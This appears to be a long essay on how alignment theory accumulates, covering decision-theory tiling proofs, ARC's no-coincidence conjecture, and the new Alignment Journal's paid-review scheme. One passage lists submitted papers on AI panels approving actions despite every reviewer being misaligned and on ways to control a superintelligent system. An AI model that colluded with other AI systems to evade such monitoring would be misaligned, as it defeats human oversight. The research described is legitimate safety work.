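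In the third theorem, the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 but not what it will choose. This is nearer to what Demski and colleagues wanted, but it needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its future choice will be without knowing which choice it will make. They compare such an agent to a chess player who knows exactly how good their next move will be before finding it. Demski thought the first proofs relied on assumptions that were too strong, so later in 2025 he tried another approach in which versions of the agent at different times can communicate.

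### Missing rewards or a hard problem

The first theorem could probably have appeared much earlier. Dai had proposed UDT 1.1 by 2010, the year Yudkowsky described what makes a decision problem fair. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out on LessWrong that the main obstacle to tiling, Löb's theorem about what a formal system can prove about itself, does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not prove that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues still had to define self-modification precisely, but several people could presumably have done so. A theorem that confirmed what most interested readers already believed would have brought its author little credit on the forum.

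The theorem researchers really want is much harder to prove. UDT relies on what an agent believed before it learned anything, and a realistic agent also learns by thinking. Before it has had time to think, its beliefs about mathematics may be almost arbitrary, and so a poor basis for commitments.

A variation on Nesov's puzzle shows what a better theory would have to do. Omega now uses a biased coin and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega takes those tosses into account when predicting the agent's behaviour, the agent should use them too. If they suggest that heads has probability *q*, paying is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, so the agent should pay only if *q* is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An agent that learns by thinking needs a similar way to decide which of its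 conclusions to use. Demski and colleagues had ideas about this but did not yet know how to define an "observation" that comes from thinking.

MIRI's 2016 work on logical induction supplied some of the necessary mathematics. Martín Soto and Demski used it in 2023 to build a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues admit that this version was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. These researchers were already trying to solve the problem, so a journal would not have removed the main difficulty. University philosophers, who get credit for papers, do not seem to have published such a theorem either, though few may have been interested.

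Some of the delay was in publication rather than discovery. The approach behind the third theorem came from work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen had done as interns at MIRI. An appendix to *Understanding Trust* explains Sam Eisenstat's previously unpublished modification of logical induction. Demski knew about this work, but an equally able researcher who did not would have had to reinvent it. A lack of rewards may therefore explain why an easy theorem and some useful intermediate results stayed out of the literature, but there is still no convincing theorem because the subject is difficult.

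### The no-coincidence conjecture

Another line of work attracted outside researchers within months of publication. It began with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, but if 11% of the digits were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

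The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman posted in early 2025, turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on bits. A circuit is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose a reversible circuit works on strings of 3*n* bits, and no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, about 2ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros should give outputs that also end in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no such inputs for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

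The conjecture is that a fast checking program can recognise such reasons. The program receives a circuit and a short hint. For every circuit with the surprising property, some hint makes the program accept it, but for 99% of random circuits no hint does. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle of a certain broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false. ARC's weaker version allows the checker to make mistakes on a small fraction of circuits.

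ARC cares about this because it is also surprising that a trained neural network performs far better than a random one. If every surprising structure has a reason that can be written down, the network's performance should have one too. According to the post, a refutation might lead ARC to change its research direction.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, according to the LessWrong version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, but most outsiders didn't see it until about two years later. A few people heard about it sooner. *refuting NCP*, a personal website note that seems to predate the post, mentions ARC's excitement about the principle and tries out rougher versions of the conjecture.

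Readers responded quickly to the post. One had an idea for raising the 99% that was too long for a comment, and published it on 7 March as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). That post shows that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, in which the 99% can be as close to 100% as one likes for circuits without the surprising property. Its author suspected that the conjecture was false but expected a disproof to be very hard, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Someone on ARC's side replied, questioning whether there was any reason to believe the extra assumption.

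### From circuits to neural networks

Circuits are only a stand-in for the systems ARC wants to understand. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because a surprising property is informative only if a random network would almost never have it.

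They found that this depends on the activation function, the rule each artificial neuron uses to turn its input into an output. One popular rule, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its average output is therefore positive, which makes the network's responses to different inputs more alike with each layer. Subtracting the average, which is about 0.4 for inputs that follow a standard bell curve, reverses the effect.

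Their formula shows how this happens. Suppose a very wide network's responses to two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 at one layer. With ordinary ReLU, the correlation rises to 0.61 at the next layer and 0.68 at the one after. With the shifted version, it falls to 0.43 and then 0.36. Over many layers, the first network's responses to nearly all inputs become alike, while the second's become uncorrelated. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that correlations shrink toward zero this way if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. Their calculation leaves out some small effects of finite width, and the network usually has to become exponentially wider as it gets deeper.

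Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a new version of the conjecture, in which the surprising property is that no input from a chosen set makes all the network's outputs negative. They did not try to prove it. They wrote that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common.

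The two follow-ups use ARC's work in different ways. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* takes ARC's conjecture as a premise. ARC's work motivated Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem about correlations, but the theorem does not depend on it, and the proof relies mainly on methods from a 2022 book by Daniel Roberts and colleagues.

### Why outsiders took up one problem sooner

Specialists could easily start working on ARC's conjecture because it is precisely stated, and Neyman's post has a section on why theoretical computer scientists should find it interesting. Neyman had a doctorate from Columbia University's theory group and had already discussed the conjecture with several professors. Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Open Philanthropy had given him a grant for work connecting his field with alignment. A researcher who wanted to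 contribute to UDT had to learn a more specialised literature and then decide what a satisfactory theorem would look like.

Neyman also described versions of the conjecture that had failed. In an earlier version, ARC considered circuits that always output 1, but many random circuits do this, and a checker could usually detect it by trying a few inputs. In a comment, someone from ARC described an even earlier version about counting triangles in networks of points, which turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. Academic papers often leave out such false starts. Describing them let Neyman show why the final version was better, and could keep readers from repeating them.

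One commenter, who had been confused about the principle's meaning and purpose even while at ARC, thanked Neyman for clarifying them in the post. Evidently, an organisation that puts off explaining its ideas can build up research debt among its own members.

The contrast between the two cases is smaller if one measures them the same way. The fifteen years for UDT is the time to a proof, while the less than one year for the no-coincidence conjecture is the time to an extension. UDT also had an important extension within six months, when Dai posted UDT 1.1. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper also appeared in 2025, but it left the no-coincidence conjecture open.

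Rapid interest from outsiders also did not mean that ARC was close to solving the problem. ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time when Neyman posted it. *Competing with sampling* attributes ARC's fastest progress since 2022 to a different, more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling. In a 2026 overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, wrote that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using structure in a network, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

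His overview also suggests which work newcomers can do. He thought ARC could ask one academic to extend its estimation methods to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and another to study Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers. Each could start from a kind of system they already knew. Outsiders would have to learn much of the agenda before they could help with the work on realistic data, although he thought somebody could eventually separate out suitable pieces.

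### Evidence about the whole field

Two cases can't show how often alignment theorists build on each other's work. In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues gathered forum posts and papers on alignment into a dataset for "Researching Alignment Research". They found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. They also thought the field was hard for newcomers to understand because researchers preferred to share ideas quickly and informally. The field they mapped was smaller than it is in 2026, and mapping topics and authors can't show whether one result depended on another.

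Ordinary citation databases would understate how much later work builds on earlier work. *Understanding Trust* has sixteen references, including five LessWrong posts and three reports or drafts from MIRI, one of them from when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute. A database limited to journals and conferences would miss at least half of the sixteen, including Dai's original proposal. The paper would then appear to draw on little earlier research, even though it continues a discussion from 2009.

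A better study would combine links between forum posts with citations in papers, and have someone read a sample to see which links show one work building on another. Forum authors often link to a post to disagree with it, and some alignment researchers have complained that finding fault with another approach attracts more attention than extending it. The study would also need to count citations of an author's own work separately, since they don't show that anyone else has built on it.

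### Reinventing the wheel

Building on earlier work also means using what other fields already know. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that some academics accuse alignment researchers of often reinventing existing ideas and neglecting the academic literature. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of the complaints the two groups make about each other, but gave no examples of reinvention.

UDT is a mixed example. Philosophers had argued long before 2009 that a rational person should sometimes carry out an earlier plan even when abandoning it looks better. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice" in a 1990 book. Dai's theory also favors commitment, but he developed it for agents that others can copy or predict, which raises problems McClennen did not have to solve. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham, apparently independently, proposed a rule in an academic journal much like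 the one Dai had posted on the forum. Schwarz's complaint that "Functional Decision Theory" was poorly connected to the existing literature supports the academics' accusation, although a missing citation alone does not show that an idea was copied.

Peer review does not reliably prevent reinvention either. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published Mary Tai's method for finding the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. She called it "Tai's model", but other researchers soon pointed out that it was the trapezoidal rule, which mathematicians had long known. Academics also repeat each other's work when they compete for priority, as structural biologists did in the races that Hill and Stein studied.

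None of this shows whether forums or universities produce more repetition. To find out, researchers could take random samples of posts and papers and ask specialists to look for earlier equivalents. They would also have to count rejected manuscripts, because an author whose paper is rejected for repeating an old result has still spent time on it. On a forum, the repeated work stays public, possibly with a comment identifying the original.

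Authors on a forum have less reason to search thoroughly for earlier work, even if they dislike wasting time. Suppose a search takes 10 hours and has a one-in-twenty chance of turning up a result that would save the author 100 hours. The expected saving is 5 hours, so an author who considers only their own time will not search. But if repeating the result would also waste 15 hours for each of ten readers, who would have to learn a second vocabulary for an idea they already know, the expected saving rises to 12.5 hours and the search is worthwhile. A journal that requires authors to compare their work with the existing literature makes them do the search for those readers' sake.

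## Paid review and a journal for alignment theory

In 2018, in a passage the EA Forum quotes, the founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. The forum was faster, but its review was not comprehensive because nobody has to read any particular post. By 2024, other alignment researchers had decided to try a conference and a journal.

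### The first ILIAD proceedings

The first ILIAD conference brought about 120 people to Berkeley for a week in August and September 2024. Its organisers knew of fields, such as game theory and cybernetics, that had benefited from an early conference followed by a journal, so they ran a trial. They recount in the *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they released nine workshop papers more than eight months after the conference, a delay they called silly. They thought two months should be the limit.

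The organisers had assigned everyone who submitted a paper two others to review, chosen at random. This guaranteed that every paper had reviewers, but many knew little about its subject. Suppose 25 people each submit a paper, with five papers on each of five topics. Only four of the 24 possible reviewers for a paper work on its topic, so the chance that neither of its two reviewers works on that topic is 20/24 × 19/23, or about 69%. The organisers also struggled to apply a consistent standard, and running the proceedings was nobody's main job.

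They had worried most that too few people would submit, but enough did. The submissions to the first issue showed that some alignment theorists wanted certification, though random assignment was a poor way to provide it.

### Paying the reviewers of ODYSSEY

The organisers of the second conference, held in August 2025 as ODYSSEY, offered to pay reviewers. A useful review would earn $200 and an excellent one $400, whether or not it was favourable. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public guide to the paper. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, plus the abstract, the cost came to about $850 a paper. If every review was paid, that average means about half earned the higher rate.

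The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The same circle of people later founded the Alignment Journal, and they took this as a hint that pay should depend on the whole exchange with the author. The conference deadline may have hurried the first reports as much as the money did. By April 2026 the organisers had not paid anyone, so ODYSSEY tested a promise of payment. They had also not asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

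Authors gave up little by taking part. They could submit a Word document or a forum post and publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards. The organisers planned to get every accepted paper into Google Scholar, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of forum posts. Authors received a citable record and a modest form of certification, though a university committee would probably not count the paper as a journal article.

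### What a reviewer abstract adds

A referee may spend days on a paper, and readers usually learn only that the journal accepted it. The reviewer abstract is an attempt to pass more of that work on to readers. The instructions for ODYSSEY suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier research. They asked reviewers to leave out an overall verdict, and to describe a fault instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge the paper themselves.

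The abstract of Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on wide neural networks states the theorem and proposes a use for it. The anonymous reviewer added that the theorem was a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known results. Authors are badly placed to say this about their own work, but it helps readers divide the credit between a paper and the work it extends. Daniel Herrmann, who signed his reviewer abstract, warned that people looking for new mathematics in Demski's "Communication & Trust" might find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought its definition of a fair decision problem was perhaps the more significant contribution. A third reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that a paper on how general abilities emerge in larger models did not explain why they appeared so suddenly.

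The organisers picked these three examples to show the idea at its best, but all three contain criticism that a reader new to the subject could use. A signed abstract also gives the reviewer some public credit, which referees seldom get under the priority rule.

Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer's abstract, but if they and the reviewer can't agree on the wording, they may withdraw the paper, and then nothing appears. The organisers feared arguments over the wording but had very few. Perhaps the abstracts were fair, or perhaps reviewers left out points that authors would have disputed. Rejected papers also get no public abstract, so a funder will usually not find out why experts disliked one.

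### How the Alignment Journal works

Organisers of the proceedings had said they might start a permanent journal if the second issue went well. *An Alignment Journal*, by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, set out detailed plans for one in April 2026. The group preferred a journal to another conference because authors could submit at any time of year, and because the group wanted referees from neighbouring disciplines as well as from among the authors.

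Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run the journal as managing editors. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, by consensus for now, and usually recruit an action editor to manage each paper's review. Seven people, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, advise on strategy. They do not normally handle papers, though one may act as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has provided additional funding, and NTT Research has given in-kind support.

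A paper must meet three requirements to be published in the Alignment Journal. Its claims must be correct, with serious caveats displayed prominently. It must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems in some principled way. It must also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, so a paper that might only be useful to somebody one day doesn't qualify. The editors will reject some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers: benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and most essays that set out a research agenda.

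Reviewers will probably agree more about the first requirement than the third. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review model* (Krummel, 2026) describes a trial in which scientists scored manuscripts separately for quality and for impact. Across 162 reviews, they agreed more on quality than on impact. The journal's wording may reduce this disagreement a little, since a paper needs to be valuable only to some group of researchers, and a reviewer from that group can judge whether it is.

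Before submitting, authors must post a preprint under their own names on arXiv or one of four other repositories. The preprint proves the date, so authors can claim priority before the journal certifies the contents. The preprint requirement could have kept some theorists from submitting, because arXiv's computer science section now requires position papers to pass peer review first. But the journal exempts types of paper that the appropriate repository won't take.

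Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, the journal is archival. It publishes the version of record, and authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference. The organisers expected this to earn more respect and to keep citations from being split among several versions. They also saw a drawback for authors, who must give a new journal work that an established one might have published. Each paper will have a permanent identifier that citation databases can use, and will be free for anyone to read and reuse. These details matter to theorists who need to show a university what they have done.

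### The position in October 2026

The journal began by inviting selected papers in September 2026. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. They now call reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

On that date the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, with two papers having none. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper through the site, and the editors then decide whether the volunteer is qualified. The physics journal *SciPost Physics* uses a similar public list. These numbers come from the first days of open submission, which is too early to judge how well recruitment works, but offering money had not immediately filled the places.

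The four papers seem to be work that had no obvious venue. One takes an earlier theorem, that a sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its environment, and extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Another is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions even if every reviewer is misaligned. A third is about when an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe, and the fourth reviews the limitations of 23 proposed ways to control a superintelligent system.

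The list is public, so if a paper disappears from it without being published, people can infer that the journal rejected it or that its authors withdrew it. The organisers acknowledge that this might deter some authors, but say that several successful machine learning conferences already reveal rejections and that most comments they received on the plan were favourable.

### What a reviewer could earn

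In April the organisers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Under one possible scale they gave, a reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and the editor could double that sum for an excellent review. The reviewer would receive another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

| For a 20-page paper | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
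|---|---|---|
| Base pay ($100 + 20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

For long papers, the pay scale rewards excellence more than speed. On a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $500, while speed earns at most $400, for a reply on the first day. On a 10-page paper, the base is $300, so a standard review finished in one week would earn $600 ($300 + 3 × $100), the same as an excellent review that took all four weeks. Most reviewers would choose the quick review, since they can be sure when they will finish but not whether the editor will consider their work excellent.

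The journal has the same problem with reviewers that funders have with researchers, on a smaller scale. Anyone can see when a report arrives, but only an expert can tell how carefully the reviewer read the paper. In the experiments that Boudreau surveyed, payment made reviewers quicker without changing their judgements, so there is better evidence for the speed bonus than for the doubling for quality. In October the journal promised on its website a bonus for early reports, without stating any amounts.

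The fee is reasonable for a student and modest for a senior theorist. If a standard review took ten hours, $600 would come to $60 an hour, while ARC's advertised salaries work out at $75 to $200 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Some of the most suitable reviewers can't accept payment, including most people who work for government bodies such as AISI and many foreign students in the United States. The organisers would let these reviewers direct the money to a nonprofit, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

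They thought an average of about $3,000 a paper would be well spent, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At the rates in the table, two standard reviews and one excellent one with an abstract would cost $2,700. If the editors also rejected two reviewed papers for each one they accepted, and paid for three standard reviews of each rejected paper, that would add $3,600, bringing the total to $6,300 per published paper. Donors will have to cover this, because the journal plans not to charge authors.

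### Publishing work that is not new

The journal departs from the priority rule in two ways. It does not strictly require novelty, so it can accept a paper that explains or connects existing results. It also invites negative results, including refutations of published claims and failed attempts at formalisation, if the author can say why they failed. The organisers of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* had already told a reader who wanted to classify definitions of "agent" that they would ask whether a paper was worth writing, not whether it was new enough to publish.

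Authors could therefore get credit for clear explanations and well-described failures, which usually get little but reduce the research debt that newcomers face. Researchers who are scooped might benefit too. Hill and Stein found that editors impose most of the penalty for being scooped, and an editor who doesn't insist on novelty has less reason to reject the second proof of a theorem. But the second proof must still be the most valuable thing for somebody to read, and it may not be once the first is available.

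The policy could also help with intermediate results. In the earlier example of two rivals, hiding the first step became the better choice when only the second could appear as a paper. If the journal accepted both steps, sharing the first would again be the better choice. This will not work for every lemma, since many are too small to meet the journal's standard of value.

One risk is that credit goes to the wrong person. Suppose Ann posts a rough theorem on a forum, and Ben writes a clear account of it that the journal publishes. Ben's paper is easier to find and more respectable to cite, so later authors may cite only Ben, and Ann will have less reason to post her next result early. A reviewer who knows the forum can explain Ann's role in the reviewer abstract, but one from another discipline might never have heard of her.

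A novelty requirement also restrains editors. If they wrongly call a theorem new, a critic can prove the mistake by producing the earlier theorem. Nobody can similarly prove that a paper is not the most valuable thing to read, so authors have to trust the editors' taste. For failed attempts, the journal limits the danger by asking authors to explain the failure, which keeps out those who simply gave up.

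The rules on earlier publication do less to encourage write-ups. An author who has published a short version at a conference or workshop must extend it substantially, and adding the missing proofs is not enough. Someone who published a sketch at a conference therefore can't count on the journal to reward them for making it checkable. The rule doesn't seem to affect forum posts or preprints, where most of the unfinished write-ups are.

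### Whether pay drives out goodwill

The organisers themselves listed several objections, the first being that money might replace reviewers' wish to help. They cited a study of Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price they could pay for lateness. Reviewers who had felt a duty to the field might likewise start to consider whether $600 was enough for the work.

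The organisers reply that the payments are an experiment, and that they will change or scrap them if they do harm. But the day-care study suggests that goodwill may not return when the money stops, because parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fines. Alignment theory has no strong custom of formal refereeing to lose, but Shah and others review colleagues' drafts privately as a favour, and a visible price for reviewing could weaken that habit.

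Payments may cause quarrels too. Reviewers may resent the editor's opinion of their work or suspect that favourable reviews pay better, and editors may be generous to their friends. The organisers have considered letting a paper's other reviewers decide how to divide part of the money, which would give the editor less control over payments. They also worry that academics will see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable donations.

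### Whether prestige becomes a bottleneck

A successful journal would create a different problem if funders and employers started to look for its name on CVs. Theorists would then choose topics its editors liked and wait for their approval. The organisers acknowledged early on that they might create a bottleneck for people seeking status. They promised to publish figures on delays, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community found the journal useful.

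Readers infer quality from a journal's name even when they know they shouldn't. Liam Kofi Bright and Heesen have argued for abolishing review before publication. Yet in *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), a post on his blog The Sooty Empiric, Bright advises students to care where they publish, because others will judge them by it. He adds that a journal's reputation is partly self-fulfilling, since authors send what they think is their best work to the most admired journals. A new journal has to attract such work without already having a reputation.

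Merit alone may not make a journal prestigious. *How Nature Became a 'Prestige' Journal* attributes Nature's survival after 1869 partly to a rich publisher, well-connected supporters and quick publication, at a time when most of its competitors were struggling. The Alignment Journal has donors and eminent advisers, and it aims to publish quickly. It could therefore become prestigious before anybody has tested whether its reviewers pick good papers.

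The organisers want a modest standard for acceptance and a few awards for the best papers, so that rejection matters less. They concede that this would move the prestige to the awards, which editors would give out with less explanation and less chance of appeal.

Some readers need such signals more than others. Herzog (2026), in *Academic publishing as a public good*, speculates that small fields with clear boundaries, where people know each other, have less trouble deciding what to read. If so, regulars on the Alignment Forum can manage without a journal. Funders and mathematicians outside that circle need one, and the organisers say they want to make the best results legible to such people.

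### Philosophy and company money

When the organisers announced the journal, a reader asked if it would take very speculative philosophy, including ideas that were still unclear to their author. He thought most of the important questions in alignment were of this kind. The organisers replied that they could review a subject well only if they had a good editor for it. They added that a new technical journal might suffer if people thought its standards were lax, but that they saw no point in a journal that left out the important work.

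The scope they later published includes moral philosophy, metaethics among it, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is one of the senior editors. But the journal requires claims to be precise, which still excludes much of what the reader had in mind. He conceded that his own examples probably couldn't go in a journal. Updateless decision theory began as a forum post and took years to become precise, so forums will still be needed for ideas that aren't yet precise.

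Another reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to make their favourite kinds of research more prestigious. One of the organisers thought the risk of bias, and the appearance of it, would outweigh the benefit. He was more open to personal gifts from people who work or have worked at such companies, and hoped for a broad range of donors like arXiv's. The journal doesn't refuse all corporate support, since it has had help from NTT Research, which belongs to a Japanese telecommunications company.

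Company influence could also come through the journal's editors and advisers. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser, works on safety at OpenAI. This is hard to avoid in a small field where companies employ so many of the experts, but the editors will need firm rules about who handles a colleague's paper.

### Two other models

The online journal *Distill* is both an inspiration and a warning to the organisers. From 2017 it published unusually clear articles on machine learning, many with interactive diagrams, and gave authors a way to earn academic credit for good explanations. In July 2021 its volunteer editors stopped taking new submissions because they had burned out and had begun to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish such articles themselves. The editors had also found it hard to coach authors while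 judging their papers impartially.

The Alignment Journal has avoided some of this. It does not plan to support interactive articles, may start with plain PDFs, and has staff for software and operations. The ILIAD organisers both mentored authors and chose papers, but intended to separate the two jobs as they grew. *Distill*'s editors burned out, however, and in April the Alignment Journal planned to pay reviewers but not editors.

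The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, commissions experts to evaluate research that is already public, without running a journal. By the time of one appeal for support, it had completed more than 55 sets of evaluations. It publishes the evaluations and ratings with the authors' responses and links to the paper, which the authors can still submit to any journal. It therefore certifies research but relies on others to keep the dated record.

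The Unjournal's case against journals is that a paper's venue is a noisy signal. Its *Global priorities* argues that acceptance depends partly on connections and clever strategy, and that readers can't tell why a paper ended up where it did. A published evaluation shows them what the experts thought, including experts who disliked the work. The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts do this only for accepted papers. But a list of evaluations is harder to put on a CV than a journal article, and committees know how to count articles.

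The two projects share people and may divide the field between them. David Reinstein, who speaks for The Unjournal, helped write the Alignment Journal's plans. The Unjournal has mostly covered economics and other social sciences and is now moving into the economics and governance of AI. In an April discussion paper, *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), it asked whether it should also take on technical safety research, without duplicating the Alignment Journal.

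The same paper describes how hard it is to review work quickly. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published a forum post arguing that one common method of training AI systems was becoming very inefficient. He based his figures partly on charts with no numbers on their axes, and The Unjournal thought it was well placed to audit his calculation. Six months later nobody had published an independent check, newer research had changed the evidence, and The Unjournal was asking its evaluators whether an audit would still be useful.
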